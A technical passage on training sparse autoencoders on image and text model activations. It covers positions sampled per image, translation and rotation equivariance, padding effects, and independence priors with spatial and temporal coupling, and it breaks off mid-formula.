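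*From Activation to Intervention* (2026) also shuffles the vectors of a vision transformer before training, "to mitigate location-induced correlations". It then encodes the images in their original order, which makes it easy to reassemble the code maps.

### More images or more positions

SAE training on language models involves the same choice, with a passage of text in place of an image and a token (a word or piece of a word) in place of a position. In an early SAE project on a one-layer language model, researchers sampled 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages, shuffled the resulting 10 billion vectors, and trained on just over 8 billion of them without repeating any. In their experience, avoiding repetition was important for good results, and both repeated passes and too many tokens per passage seemed to contribute to dead latents. They did not test these effects rigorously, but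 their approach was very different from making hundreds of passes over ten positions per image.

Vision projects also vary widely in how many training vectors they use. *From Activation to Intervention* used 100 million for ImageNet, with 256 patches per image. That is less than a third of the 328 million vectors in one pass over the full training set.

For a fixed number of vectors, more images are better than more positions. All four combinations below give about 12.8 million vectors.

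| Positions per image | Images | Effective sample size at $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.8 million | 12.8 million |
| 10 | 1.28 million | 6.7 million |
| 100 | 128,000 | 1.2 million |
| 784 | 16,300 | 0.16 million |

Correlation is much stronger in the satellite images that Benson, Yang and Reichstein (2026) studied in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs on vectors that each describe a pixel 10 metres wide, and grouped the pixels into 64×64 patches. For two types of SAE, only 23 to 32% of the latents' variance was within a patch. This suggests a correlation of roughly 0.7 or more between pixels in the same patch, which would make all 4,096 pixels equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. They built each training batch from 512 patches, taking 128 uniformly sampled pixels from each patch, plus eight anchor pixels and two pixels near each anchor.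 A batch therefore had about 77,000 pixels, but may be equivalent to fewer than a thousand independent ones for estimating a typical latent's average activation. To fit simpler methods such as PCA, they took one pixel from each of 100,000 patches.

More images also cost more, because the network has to process each one. Let $c_{\text{img}}$ be the cost of running the network on an image and $c_{\text{vec}}$ the cost of training the SAE on one vector. With $m$ random positions per image, the cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to

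$$\Big(\frac{c_{\text{img}}}{m}+c_{\text{vec}}\Big)\big[1+(m-1)\rho\big],$$

which is lowest at

$$m^* = \sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{img}}}{c_{\text{vec}}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}} .$$

Running InceptionV1 up to mixed3b takes roughly 910 million multiplications per image. The SAE's encoder and decoder have 3.7 million weights in total, and a training step takes about three multiplications per weight, or 11 million per vector. Running the network on an image therefore takes roughly 82 times as much compute as training the SAE on one vector, and the best number of positions per image is 27 at $\rho=0.1$ and 14 at $\rho=0.3$. At $\rho=0.1$, taking ten positions requires about 20% more compute than the optimum, while taking one position or all 784 requires about six times as much.

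By this calculation, ten positions per image is a reasonable choice as long as new images are available. With 27 positions per image, however, ImageNet yields only 35 million vectors, and Gorton trained on about 145 times as many. Once every image has been used, taking new positions from the same images is better than repeating old vectors, especially for small features.

The SAE can train on more than ten positions per image without storing them all at once if a new set of ten is drawn periodically. Drawing a new set on every pass would multiply the total computation by about nine, because the convolutional network would have to process every image again each time. Drawing one every 40 passes would add only about a fifth, and the SAE would see about ten different sets over 390 passes. With uniform sampling, a feature that occurs at a single position in each of 1,280 images would then be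 sampled in about 150 of them instead of 16.

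## Translation equivariance and its limits

Flattening drops the coordinates before training, but a trained SAE is still translation equivariant. If the contents of a feature map shift by three positions, the code map shifts by three positions and otherwise stays the same. This holds because the SAE applies the same encoder at every position, regardless of how strongly the training samples were correlated. However, the network that produces the feature maps is only approximately equivariant when an object moves in the input image.

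### Why the code map follows the feature map

Let $F(x)_p$ be the channel vector at position $p$ for image $x$, and let $T_s$ be the shift of the image that should move the feature map by $s$ positions. The feature map is equivariant if

$$F(T_s x)_p = F(x)_{p-s}.$$

A flattened SAE applies the same encoder $E$ at every position, so its code map is $Z(x)_p = E(F(x)_p)$. Therefore

$$Z(T_s x)_p = E\big(F(T_s x)_p\big) = E\big(F(x)_{p-s}\big) = Z(x)_{p-s}.$$

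The same argument applies to the decoder, so the reconstruction shifts as well. The proof requires only that the encoder is the same at every position and receives a single channel vector, so it holds even for an untrained SAE. With BatchTopK, it holds only once the fixed threshold is in use. Adding a term to the encoder that depends on row and column would break equivariance.

An SAE trained on whole feature maps has no such guarantee and must learn each pattern separately at every location. With eight times as many latents as inputs, it would have about 3.0 million latents at mixed3b, exactly enough to copy each of the flattened SAE's 3,840 atoms at all 784 positions. Each copy would also have to learn from its own examples. Each copy of the earlier feature, which occurs at one position in each of 1,280 images, would have fewer than two examples on average. A flattened SAE can use all 1,280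 to train a single atom.

### Shifts smaller than the grid step

The grid step at mixed3b is 8 pixels, so moving the image by 8 pixels moves the feature map by one position. Moving it by 3 pixels does not correspond to a whole number of positions, so the proof does not apply. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, calls this periodic equivariance because the property holds only for shifts by multiples of a fixed number of pixels, which doubles with every layer of stride 2. In two dimensions, only one shift in 64 is a multiple of 8 pixels along both axes. The grid step is 16 pixels in the mixed4 layers and 32 in mixed5, so the proof covers only one shift in 256 and one in 1,024, respectively.

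As an example of what can happen in between, take a one-dimensional layer with two channels, stride 2 and kernels of width 2, so that position $p$ covers pixels $2p$ and $2p+1$. The kernel weights are (3, 0) for the first channel and (0, 4) for the second. The input is black except for one pixel of value 1.

| Bright pixel | Vector at position 2 | Vector at position 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | (3, 0) | (0, 0) |
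| 5 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |
| 6 | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |

Moving the dot by two pixels shifts its channel vector by one position, as proved, but moving it by one pixel replaces the vector with a perpendicular one. With the earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), a TopK encoder with $k=1$ selects atom 1 for a dot on an even pixel and atom 2 for a dot on an odd one. Both latents represent a bright dot, and someone inspecting them might find no visual difference.

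A pattern at mixed3b can lie at 64 offsets from the grid. The SAE might use several latents for one pattern, or a single latent whose activation varies with the offset. This should affect fine textures more than large, smooth shapes, which change little over a few pixels.

Layers that skip positions break translation equivariance because of aliasing. A grid can represent a signal faithfully only if it has at least two samples per cycle of the finest detail. When a layer skips positions, finer detail shows up as a false coarse pattern that depends on where the samples fall. The standard remedy is to blur before skipping positions. Zhang's version, BlurPool, computes a layer's output at every position, averages neighbours, and then discards every second position.

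In the example, blurring with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ gives (0, 1) and (1.5, 1) at positions 1 and 2 when the dot is on pixel 4, and (0.75, 2) and (0.75, 0) at positions 2 and 3 when it is on pixel 5. The vectors still differ, but the autoencoder now selects atom 3 at position 2 both times, with activations of 1.7 and 2.05. Each channel's total over the grid also stays the same, at 1.5 for the first channel and 2 for the second, whereas without blurring the first channel's total fell from 3 to 0.

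### How much small shifts matter in trained networks

Zhang compared the feature maps of shifted images with correspondingly shifted versions of those of the original images, using a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Shifts and convolutions wrapped around at the edges, which ruled out border effects. Equivariance was exact before the first subsampling step and deteriorated with each one. BlurPool reduced the deviations throughout the network.

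On ImageNet, the strongest blur made ResNet-50 assign the same class to two shifted versions of an image 2.1 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the filter. Zhang had not expected this increase, since blurring removes information.

Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured how often a one-pixel change alters a network's top prediction. When they shrank a photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, the rate approached 30% for some networks. With ordinary crops, it was 6 to 7% for three networks from the PyTorch library. When they trained classifiers on intermediate layers, predictions from early layers changed less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. This trend suggests that code maps from mixed3b should be steadier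 than those from mixed5b, although we can't tell from a changed prediction which latents changed.

The networks had trained on randomly placed crops, so they had seen many shifted images. Azulay and Weiss found that this made them stable mainly on images that resembled the training set. For unusual images, the predictions of all three networks they tested changed in nearly 30% of cases. Training the whole-map SAE on shifted feature maps might similarly teach it to handle shifts in familiar scenes, but without the guarantee that shared weights provide.

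They also explain that blurring is only a partial remedy because a later nonlinearity can reintroduce the fine detail that the blur removed. Suppose a blurred signal, after subsampling, is (0, 4, 4, 0) for one placement of a dot and (1, 6, 1, 0) for the next. Both sum to 8. If the nonlinearity then sets values below 5 to zero, the first signal disappears and the second keeps its 6. In their tests, shifting a shrunken image by one pixel still changed about 15% of predictions by networks with BlurPool.

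An SAE's encoder is also nonlinear, so a latent near its threshold could switch on and off as an object moves, even if the feature map changes smoothly.

*Frequency Pooling* (2021) points out that BlurPool makes outputs steadier under shifts but not strictly equivariant, and proposes a pooling step that keeps only the low frequencies. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (2020) shows that a network can be invariant without blurring if it chooses adaptively which samples to keep, although some blur still improves accuracy. Leterme, Polisano and colleagues (2022) find in *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* that the first max pooling layer can reduce aliasing, depending on the frequency and orientation of the filter before it, so some channels are probably much steadier than others. *Lost in Translation* (2024) reports that sensitivity to shifts has persisted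 in newer networks.

These remedies change the network, so they don't help someone who wants to understand InceptionV1 as it is. One can instead compute its output on a finer grid. Zhang mentions a known method that removes the strides and spreads out the weights of later kernels to match, but it requires much more computation and memory. Running the original network on 64 shifted copies of an image and interleaving the results would serve the same purpose at mixed3b, apart from differences at the borders. The code map would then have a value for every pixel. This would take too much computation for training on ImageNet, but it is practical for the few images used to interpret a latent, where it would show directly whether the latent depends on the offset.

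### Zero padding and absolute position

The equivariance condition also fails near the border, where windows reach into the padding. If the image moves by one grid step, exact equivariance is guaranteed only where the window is complete both before and after the move. At mixed3b, 289 positions have complete windows, and the guarantee covers 272 of them.

Padding also lets a network detect where things are. Suppose a one-dimensional kernel copies to each position the value of its right-hand neighbour. A bright pixel at the right edge produces a response one position to its left, but the response to a bright pixel at the left edge would fall outside the grid. The maximum over all positions is therefore 1 for a pixel at the right edge and 0 for the same pixel at the left edge.

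Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, trained a network with a single 5×5 kernel and zero padding to distinguish identical patches in the top left and bottom right corners of an image, which it did perfectly. They then surrounded the images with increasingly wide black borders. ResNet-18 could still tell the two locations apart when the border was 128 pixels wide, which is more than the 112 pixels between the center of a 224-pixel image and its nearest edge.

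In another experiment, networks were trained to recognise whether a red square was to the left or right of a green one. During training, one order always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom, so the networks could rely on location instead of order. Testing them with the locations swapped showed whether they did.

| Border handling | Accuracy, same locations | Accuracy, swapped locations |
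|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output size unchanged | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Full convolution pads the input with enough zeros that every kernel weight is applied to every pixel, so no response falls outside the grid. On photographs, full convolution and BlurPool each raised the consistency of ResNet-18 under shifts from 86.4% to about 88.4%, and together they raised it to 90.0%. Border effects and aliasing therefore seem to be largely separate problems.

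Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, tested whether position could be predicted from the feature maps of networks trained only to classify images. They froze each network, resized feature maps from five depths to 28×28, and trained one small convolution to predict how far to the right each position lies. The rank correlation between predicted and true values was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152. When the convolution received the image itself, the correlation was 0.01. Both networks also scored well on entirely black images, which have no content that could reveal position.

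Two of their other results are relevant to flattening. With a 1×1 kernel, which processes one position at a time as a flattened SAE does, the correlation for VGG16 was still 0.54. When they used feature maps from one depth at a time, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the earliest map to 0.66 for the last. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) reports that networks encode position in the channels, so the information remains after averaging over the grid. If position occupies particular directions in channel space, an SAE can learn atoms for it. The SAE's code map still shifts with the feature map, but a feature map that encodes position does not shift exactly with the image.

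When Islam and colleagues removed the padding from the already trained VGG16, the correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021) finds that zero padding encodes more absolute position than other common types. These results seem to conflict with the table above, where networks without padding relied on location the most, but Kayhan and van Gemert trained their networks without padding. Such networks can use the fact that kernels cover border pixels less often than central ones. Removing padding from a network trained with it mainly removes a positional cue that the network learned to use.

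At mixed3b, the image border cannot affect positions whose windows lie entirely inside the image, so a latent that prefers the upper part of this interior must be responding to something in the picture, such as sky. Later layers have too few of these positions for the same test, with only 9 of 196 at mixed4a and none from mixed4b onwards. For those layers, one could run the network on a plain grey image. Every position then receives the same content, so a latent that is active only in some places is responding to the border.

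### Animals on the left and right

Bozoukov found latents in mixed4b and mixed4c that might carry information about position. The examples are latents concentrated on the 5×5 branch that seem to detect either animals on the left or right side of the picture or animals facing left or right. It is unclear from the description which of these they detect.

If the latents do track location in the picture, border effects are a plausible source, since every window at mixed4b reaches into the padding. But the latents could instead track pose. Photographers often leave space in front of an animal, so one that faces right may tend to stand on the left, and a collection of example images would show both the pose and the location. The latent could also be detecting an animal to the left of its own position. With windows 235 pixels wide, this could look like a preference for one side of the picture, although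 the latent would still be equivariant.

Moving the animal and mirroring it in place would help to decide whether a latent encodes pose, relative location or absolute location. If the animal moves by a multiple of 16 pixels against a uniform background, the activation of a pose or relative-location latent should move with it, while that of an absolute-location latent should weaken or disappear. Mirroring the animal in place should change the response of a pose latent but hardly affect the other two.

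### Rotations and reflections

Convolutional layers reuse kernels across positions but not across orientations. Rotating an image moves its contents to new positions and also changes which channels respond to them. For a rotation or reflection $g$, one might hope for a relation of the form

$$F(gx)_{gp} \approx M_g\,F(x)_p,$$

where $gp$ is the position to which $g$ moves $p$, and $M_g$ is a matrix that mixes the channels. For translations, $M_g$ leaves the vector unchanged, which is why the earlier proof works. For rotations it generally does not, so the SAE encodes a different vector and usually activates other latents. A flattened SAE therefore needs separate atoms for a curve that opens to the left and one that opens upwards, and nothing in its training records that they belong together.

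In *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Gorton (2024) trained a crosscoder on the mixed3b layer to learn these relationships. A crosscoder is an SAE variant that reconstructs several related activation vectors from one code. The vectors come from 32 versions of an image: 16 rotations, 22.5 degrees apart, and their mirror images.

Gorton again sampled ten positions per image by norm, but only within a circular mask, which avoids edge effects when the image rotates. For each version, Gorton undid the transformation on the grid of channel vectors and read out the same ten positions. Each sample thus has 32 blocks of 480 numbers, or 15,360 in total. The encoder receives only the block $a_e$ from the untransformed image, and the decoder has to predict all of them:

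$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{g}\lVert a_g-\hat a_g\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i(a_e)\,\lVert d_i\rVert .$$

Here $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, and the latent's atom $d_i$ also has 32 blocks. Each block contains the predicted channel responses to the latent's pattern after one transformation. If two latents represent the same curve in different orientations, their atoms should contain nearly the same blocks in a different order. For each pair of atoms, Gorton therefore computed the cosine similarity under all 32 reorderings and kept the highest value.

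A two-dimensional map based on these similarities had distinct clusters, which largely matched families of features that earlier work on InceptionV1 had proposed. One cluster, of divots and corners, ranged gradually from angular to curved. Comparing the blocks within a single atom also revealed its symmetry. The block for a curve matched itself only after a full turn, while the block for a line matched itself after 180 degrees.

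The atoms of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct clusters, but Gorton compared them using plain cosine similarity, without the reorderings, so part of the difference may come from the distance measure rather than the training. The evidence is also mostly visual, with block comparisons for three latents and no score for how well the clusters match the known families.

Rotation also reintroduces small shifts, because most of the 16 rotations do not map a square grid onto itself. Even a half turn can misalign the image with the grid. If the windows are centred at pixels 0, 8 and so on up to 216, turning a 224-pixel image by 180 degrees leaves the content from each window's centre 7 pixels from the centre of the matching window. These offsets may explain some of the differences between blocks.

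### Equivariant SAEs

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, separate what is in an image from how it is turned. They assume that rotating an image leaves the strengths of its features unchanged and transforms their directions by a matrix. With $a(x)$ for the activation vector, the assumption is

$$a(gx) \approx M_g \sum_i z_i(x)\,d_i .$$

The method has two parts, trained independently. The first is an SAE that should give the same code for every orientation (an invariant code, despite the method's name) and reconstruct the activations of the image in a fixed reference orientation. The simplest of three objectives feeds in the rotated version and minimises $\lVert a(x)-\hat a(gx)\rVert^2$, the squared error between the reference $a(x)$ and the output $\hat a(gx)$. The other two reconstruct the reference from itself and add a penalty if the rotated version has a different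 code or output.

The second part is a matrix $M$ that represents one rotation step. Erdogan and Lucic fit it by minimising $\lVert a(g^k x)-M^k a(x)\rVert^2$, so applying it twice should correspond to two steps. A second matrix handles reflections. Applying these matrices to the SAE's output reconstructs the activations of the rotated image.

The first test of the SAEs used artificial vectors of 16 numbers, built from 8 to 32 known features that a matrix rotates through four versions. As the number of features grew, the equivariant SAEs recovered the true directions better than ordinary ones, although their reconstructions were worse. The ordinary SAEs seem to have lowered their reconstruction error by learning directions that match no true feature.

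The next tests used images of simple shapes, galaxies and blood cells. For quarter turns, the table shows how much of the variance in the rotated images' activations the learned matrix explains, compared with assuming that the activations do not change.

| Images and network | Learned matrix | No change assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Shapes, convolutional autoencoder | 99.3% | 17.6% |
| Shapes, fully connected autoencoder | 99.8% | 66.8% |
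| Shapes, vision transformer | 98.1% | 95.0% |
| Galaxies, convolutional network | 94.2% | 90.8% |
| Blood cells, vision transformer | 88.3% | 77.7% |

With reflections included, the matrices still explained more than 97% of the variance for shapes in all three networks. For galaxies, the matrix removed only about a third of the variance that the simpler assumption left unexplained.

To measure how useful the SAEs were, Erdogan and Lucic trained classifiers on their latents or reconstructions. For shapes, the classifiers answered 180 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a certain shape was present in a certain corner and orientation. Classifiers based on equivariant SAEs did best in almost every comparison. The equivariant SAEs had lower reconstruction error than ordinary SAEs of the same size on the two autoencoders, but higher error on the vision transformer.

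The advantage was largest for questions about position or orientation and smaller for questions about whether a shape was present. An invariant code does not record how far the image was turned, so the reconstruction step must be given the rotation. This extra information may explain part of the gain if the classifiers could recover it from the reconstructions.

The galaxy experiment is the closest to flattening because Erdogan and Lucic treated the 256-number vector at each position of a middle layer as a separate sample. They then averaged over positions to classify each galaxy. Equivariant SAEs again gave the best classifiers among the SAEs but worse reconstructions than ordinary ones. With enough latents, the classifiers matched those trained directly on the network's activations. The convolutional autoencoder for shapes, by contrast, compresses the whole image into 256 numbers and leaves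 no spatial grid.

The blood-cell results were similar, except that penalising differences between codes worked best for cells and worst for galaxies. In both datasets the correct label does not depend on orientation, which favours an orientation-invariant code. These experiments show that reconstruction error can be a poor guide to usefulness, but the SAEs might rank differently on a task that required the exact orientation of a faint structure.

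For mixed3b, the matrix approach would need far fewer weights than a group crosscoder. With 3,840 latents, the crosscoder's decoder has about 59 million weights, while the matrix approach would need 1.8 million for an ordinary decoder and 0.46 million for two 480×480 matrices. This reduction assumes that one matrix can describe the rotation of every feature in the layer. Fitting $M$ to pairs of channel vectors from upright and rotated images would test that assumption before anyone trains an SAE.

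## The independence assumption in the training objective

The loss of a flattened SAE is a sum with one term per position, and each term depends only on the code at that position. In probabilistic terms, this amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent. Several recent papers argue that this assumption harms SAEs, and they change the loss or the encoder to connect neighbouring codes.

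### From a sum of losses to a product of probabilities

Suppose that each channel vector arises in two steps. First, a sparse code $z_p$ for position $p$ comes from some probability distribution, the prior. Then the atoms, weighted by this code, add up to the vector, plus Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each channel. With the atoms as the columns of a matrix $D$, Bayes' rule gives the probability of a code once the vector is known:

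$$p(z_p \mid x_p) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\lVert x_p - D z_p\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\; p(z_p).$$

Take the prior $p(z_p) \propto \exp(-\beta \sum_l |z_{p,l}|)$, under which large activations are exponentially rarer than small ones. The most probable code minimises the negative logarithm of the product. Multiplied by $2\sigma^2$, this is

$$\lVert x_p - D z_p\rVert^2 + 2\sigma^2\beta \sum_l |z_{p,l}|,$$

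which is the L1 loss with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. An SAE with an L1 penalty therefore approximates the most probable code under this model.

For a whole feature map with $P$ positions, the penalties add up, and the exponential of a sum is a product:

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_P) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\beta\sum_p\sum_l |z_{p,l}|\Big) = \prod_p \exp\!\Big(-\beta\sum_l |z_{p,l}|\Big).$$

Positions are independent when their joint distribution has one factor per position. Mencattini and colleagues prove that any loss that adds up a reconstruction term and a sparsity term per patch assumes this independence for the image patches of a vision transformer. The algebra does not depend on where the vectors come from, so the result also holds for convolutional feature maps.

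TopK has no penalty, but it also implies a prior, in which exactly $k$ latents are active at each position and every set of $k$ is equally likely. Under this prior, with $k=32$ and 3,840 latents, two neighbouring positions on the same lawn would share only 32²/3,840 ≈ 0.27 latents on average, as few as two positions from different photographs. BatchTopK links positions through a shared budget, but the link is equally strong for all pairs, so it doesn't depend on which positions are neighbours.

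### Why more data does not remove the assumption

Correlation between training samples is separate from the independence assumed in the prior. If an SAE is trained on one random position from each of a billion different images, the samples are independent and the effective sample size is a full billion. The loss still has the same form as with full grids, its average approaches the same value, and the best dictionary is the same. Correlation between samples makes the estimate of the average loss less precise, but it doesn't change the prior, which is part of the loss itself. Shuffling doesn't change the prior either.

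Enough data can outweigh a poor prior on quantities that all the data share, such as the atoms, just as a thousand coin tosses outweigh a wrong guess about the coin. But more data doesn't weaken the prior's influence on each code, because every new position adds a new code along with its vector.

### The same argument for text

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, made this argument for language models, and Mencattini and colleagues adapted their proof by replacing positions in a text with positions in an image. Lubana and colleagues show that L1-penalty SAEs, TopK SAEs, BatchTopK SAEs and JumpReLU SAEs (which learn an activation threshold for each latent) all have a prior under which codes at different tokens are independent and follow the same distribution. In the two language models they measured, however, activations were not independent across tokens, and a context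 of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance of the next token's vector.

They also criticise the fixed sparsity budget. If every code follows the same distribution, so does the number of active latents. But the intrinsic dimension of the activations, an estimate of how many directions they vary in, rose steadily with position in the text, so later tokens seem to need more latents. This objection applies most strongly to TopK. With the other methods, the number of active latents can vary from token to token, although the prior doesn't predict where it will be high.

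A budget that is too small also causes what they call support switching. While the same $k$ latents are active, the reconstructions can vary in at most $k$ directions. If the vectors around some point vary in more directions, an SAE can reconstruct them accurately only by switching to other latents within that neighbourhood. The earlier atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) illustrate this with $k=1$. For the vector (4, 1.9), the projections on atoms 1 and 3 are 4 and 3.92, so TopK selects atom 1. For (4, 2.1), they are 4 and 4.08, so TopK selects atom 3. Two positions on one object could easily differ by that little, yet their codes would have no latent in common. Support switching follows from the small budget alone, so a better prior over neighbouring positions would not remove it without reducing accuracy.

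As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues split each activation into a predictable and a novel part:

$$x_t \approx D z_t^{\text{pred}} + D z_t^{\text{novel}}.$$

An attention layer computes the predictable code from the preceding tokens, weighting them by their relevance to the current token. An ordinary TopK or BatchTopK encoder then computes the novel code from the remainder. Only the novel codes are independent under the new prior, so the complete codes can be correlated over time.

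They trained this model on one billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. On web text it explained 79% of the variance, the same as BatchTopK. The predictable part contributed about 80% of the reconstruction's norm, while the novel part explained most of the variance. To see which part follows slow changes in a text, they separated the activations into slowly and quickly changing components and compared each with the codes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable code's similarity to the slow component was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for ordinary SAEs. In stories with clearly separated events, predictable codes were much more alike within an event than between events.

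The comparison isn't quite even, because the predictable code can have any number of active latents. Lubana and colleagues also point out that the novel parts need not be independent. In a deeper layer of a Llama model, the novel part came to dominate during training, and they suggest that the prior of ordinary SAEs may suit such layers.

### A coupling penalty with two positions

An image has no past, but a position has neighbours on all sides. The simplest way to connect them is to penalise differences between their codes:

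$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_p \Big(\lVert x_p - D z_p\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_l |z_{p,l}|\Big) + \mu \sum_{(p,q)} \lVert z_p - z_q\rVert^2,$$

where the last sum runs over pairs of neighbouring positions. In the prior, this adds a factor for each pair that is largest when the two codes are equal, so the prior no longer splits into one factor per position.

Two positions and a single latent with an atom of length 1 are enough to see the effect. Let the vectors be $u_1$ and $u_2$ times the atom, with $\lambda=1$. The best activations $a_1$ and $a_2$ minimise

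$$(a_1-u_1)^2 + (a_2-u_2)^2 + a_1 + a_2 + \mu (a_1-a_2)^2, \qquad a_1, a_2 \ge 0 .$$

| Situation | $u_1,\ u_2$ | No coupling | $\mu=0.1$ | $\mu=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object covers both positions evenly | 4, 4 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 | 3.5, 3.5 |
| Object covers both, but glare weakens one | 4, 0.4 | 3.5, 0 | 3.2, 0.2 | 2.6, 0.8 |
| Object ends between the positions | 4, 0 | 3.5, 0 | 3.2, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |

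The coupling has no effect on an evenly covered object, but it helps when glare weakens the activation at one position. Without coupling, the L1 penalty removes the weak activation and leaves a hole in the code map, which even a small $\mu$ fills. At a boundary, the coupling penalty lowers the activation on the object, and with $\mu=0.5$ it also produces a false activation on the background.

In this example, the hole starts to fill at $\mu \approx 0.03$, and the false activation appears only above $\mu \approx 0.17$. The range between these values is useful, but its limits depend on the latent's strength, and a network has thousands of latents with different strengths.

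These are the best codes for each pair, but a flattened SAE could not produce them. Its encoder receives one vector at a time, so it returns the same code for a strength of 0.4 in the middle of an object as for 0.4 on an empty wall. Adding the penalty to its loss would change its weights and thresholds everywhere, but the encoder still could not respond to the surroundings. To fill holes selectively, it must also receive neighbouring vectors. Training then requires batches that keep neighbours together, which loses some of the noise reduction from shuffling.

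### Fragmented concepts in a vision transformer

Mencattini and colleagues attribute what they call fragmentation partly to the independence prior. In fragmentation, an SAE may split one concept across several atoms, leave holes in its activation map inside the object, or explain neighbouring patches of one region with different atoms. The second cause they name is that, at a fixed sparsity, the dictionary with the lowest reconstruction error can contain polysemantic atoms, so pieces of concepts may reconstruct the activations better than whole concepts do.

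In DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, the activations of neighbouring patches depend on each other. A patch's true neighbours explained more of its activation than an equal number of random patches from the same image. The random patches account for what the whole image has in common, so the difference comes from the patches' positions.

Their model, Spatial-SAE, writes each code as a smooth code $s_p$ plus a local code $r_p$ (they call the latter "innovation"). The coupling part of the loss is

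$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{(p,q)} \lVert s_p-s_q\rVert^2 + \kappa\sum_p \lVert r_p\rVert^2 - \sum_{(p,q)}\lVert r_p-r_q\rVert^2\Big].$$

The objective penalises differences between neighbouring smooth codes and rewards differences between neighbouring local codes. The constant $\kappa$ is large enough that this reward can never exceed the penalty on the size of the local codes. At a boundary, the smooth code can stay uniform while the local code represents the contrast, which should limit the harm that a plain coupling penalty does there.

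The encoder computes a patch's smooth code by attention over the 12 nearest patches, without access to the patch itself. A second encoder receives what the smooth code does not reconstruct. Each kind of code has its own atoms.

Mencattini and colleagues generated artificial 16×16 grids from 256 known concepts, some spread smoothly over regions and others confined to small spots. They compared Spatial-SAE with an ordinary SAE 300 times for each of four SAE types. Spatial-SAE recovered the concepts better in every comparison with TopK and BatchTopK, and in about 86% with an L1 penalty. Its reconstructions were worse in all of these cases. With JumpReLU, both recovery and reconstruction nearly always improved.

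These win rates overstate what the prior contributes, because in the artificial tests Spatial-SAE received the smooth and local parts of the data separately, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. With separate inputs and no coupling penalty, a TopK model still beat the ordinary SAE in 98 to 99% of 159 configurations. In a fairer test of the prior, both models received the separate parts. Adding a weak coupling penalty to one of them then improved its F1 score, which measures how well the active latents match the true ones, in 91% of configurations. Too much coupling can do harm, as in the two-position example. A penalty ten times as strong improved F1 in 79% of configurations, and when dictionary size, sparsity and dimension varied, it lowered F1 in a third of configurations.

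**Tests on photographs.** For real activations, Mencattini and colleagues used the last layer of DINOv2 and the ADE20K dataset, in which every pixel has a label such as wall or car. Each image has 256 patches, and the SAEs had 3,072 latents, with an average of 16 active per patch. Since nobody knows the true concepts in DINOv2, they measured fragmentation indirectly:

- Normalised F1 finds the latent that best detects each labelled class and divides its F1 score by that of a linear classifier trained for the class.
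- Region coherence compares the similarity of codes within a labelled region with the similarity across regions, using pairs of patches at equal distances.
- A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated the activation maps and the consistency of each latent across images, without knowing which SAE it came from.

Spatial-SAE scored higher on all of these measures for all four SAE types. With TopK, region coherence rose from 15.5 to 25.9. The table gives normalised F1 next to the share of variance explained, both in percent.

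| SAE type | Normalised F1, ordinary | Normalised F1, spatial | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 57.5 | 65.4 | 70.4 | 52.4 |
| BatchTopK | 55.9 | 60.3 | 69.2 | 52.4 |
| L1 penalty | 50.5 | 55.5 | 53.7 | 39.1 |
| JumpReLU | 52.1 | 56.7 | 52.2 | 41.4 |

The loss of 18 percentage points of explained variance is large, though Mencattini and colleagues call it modest. In their results for other sparsity levels, an ordinary TopK SAE explains 61.1% of the variance with 8 active latents, while Spatial-SAE needs 64 to explain as much. At this equal level of reconstruction, normalised F1 is 58.0 for the ordinary SAE and 61.0 for Spatial-SAE, with standard deviations of 1.4 and 2.3 over five seeds. The gain in F1 therefore shrinks from about 8 points to 3.

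They reply that reconstruction is the wrong goal, and that what is lost is mostly fine spatial detail. The ordinary SAE's advantage in variance explained was 0.11 for patterns that vary slowly across the grid and 0.37 for those that vary quickly. This defence is fair if the concepts of interest are large regions such as walls and skies. But the labels in ADE20K also cover whole regions, so latents that do the same tend to score better. A latent for window frames might be interpretable and still match the mask for "building" poorly.

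### Neighbouring tokens that share latents

*Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling et al., 2025) couples only some of the latents. It sets aside 20% as high-level latents, which should capture a text's topic and therefore change little from one token to the next. The other 80% are not coupled, so they can vary with details such as grammar and punctuation.

A plain penalty on differences has a loophole: the SAE can satisfy it with high-level latents that are constant everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues use a contrastive loss to close it. Each batch contains $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. With $h_t^{(i)}$ for the high-level code of the later token in pair $i$ and $s$ for cosine similarity, the loss is

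$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log\frac{\exp\big(s(h_t^{(i)},\,h_{t-1}^{(i)})\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(s(h_t^{(i)},\,h_{t-1}^{(j)})\big)},$$

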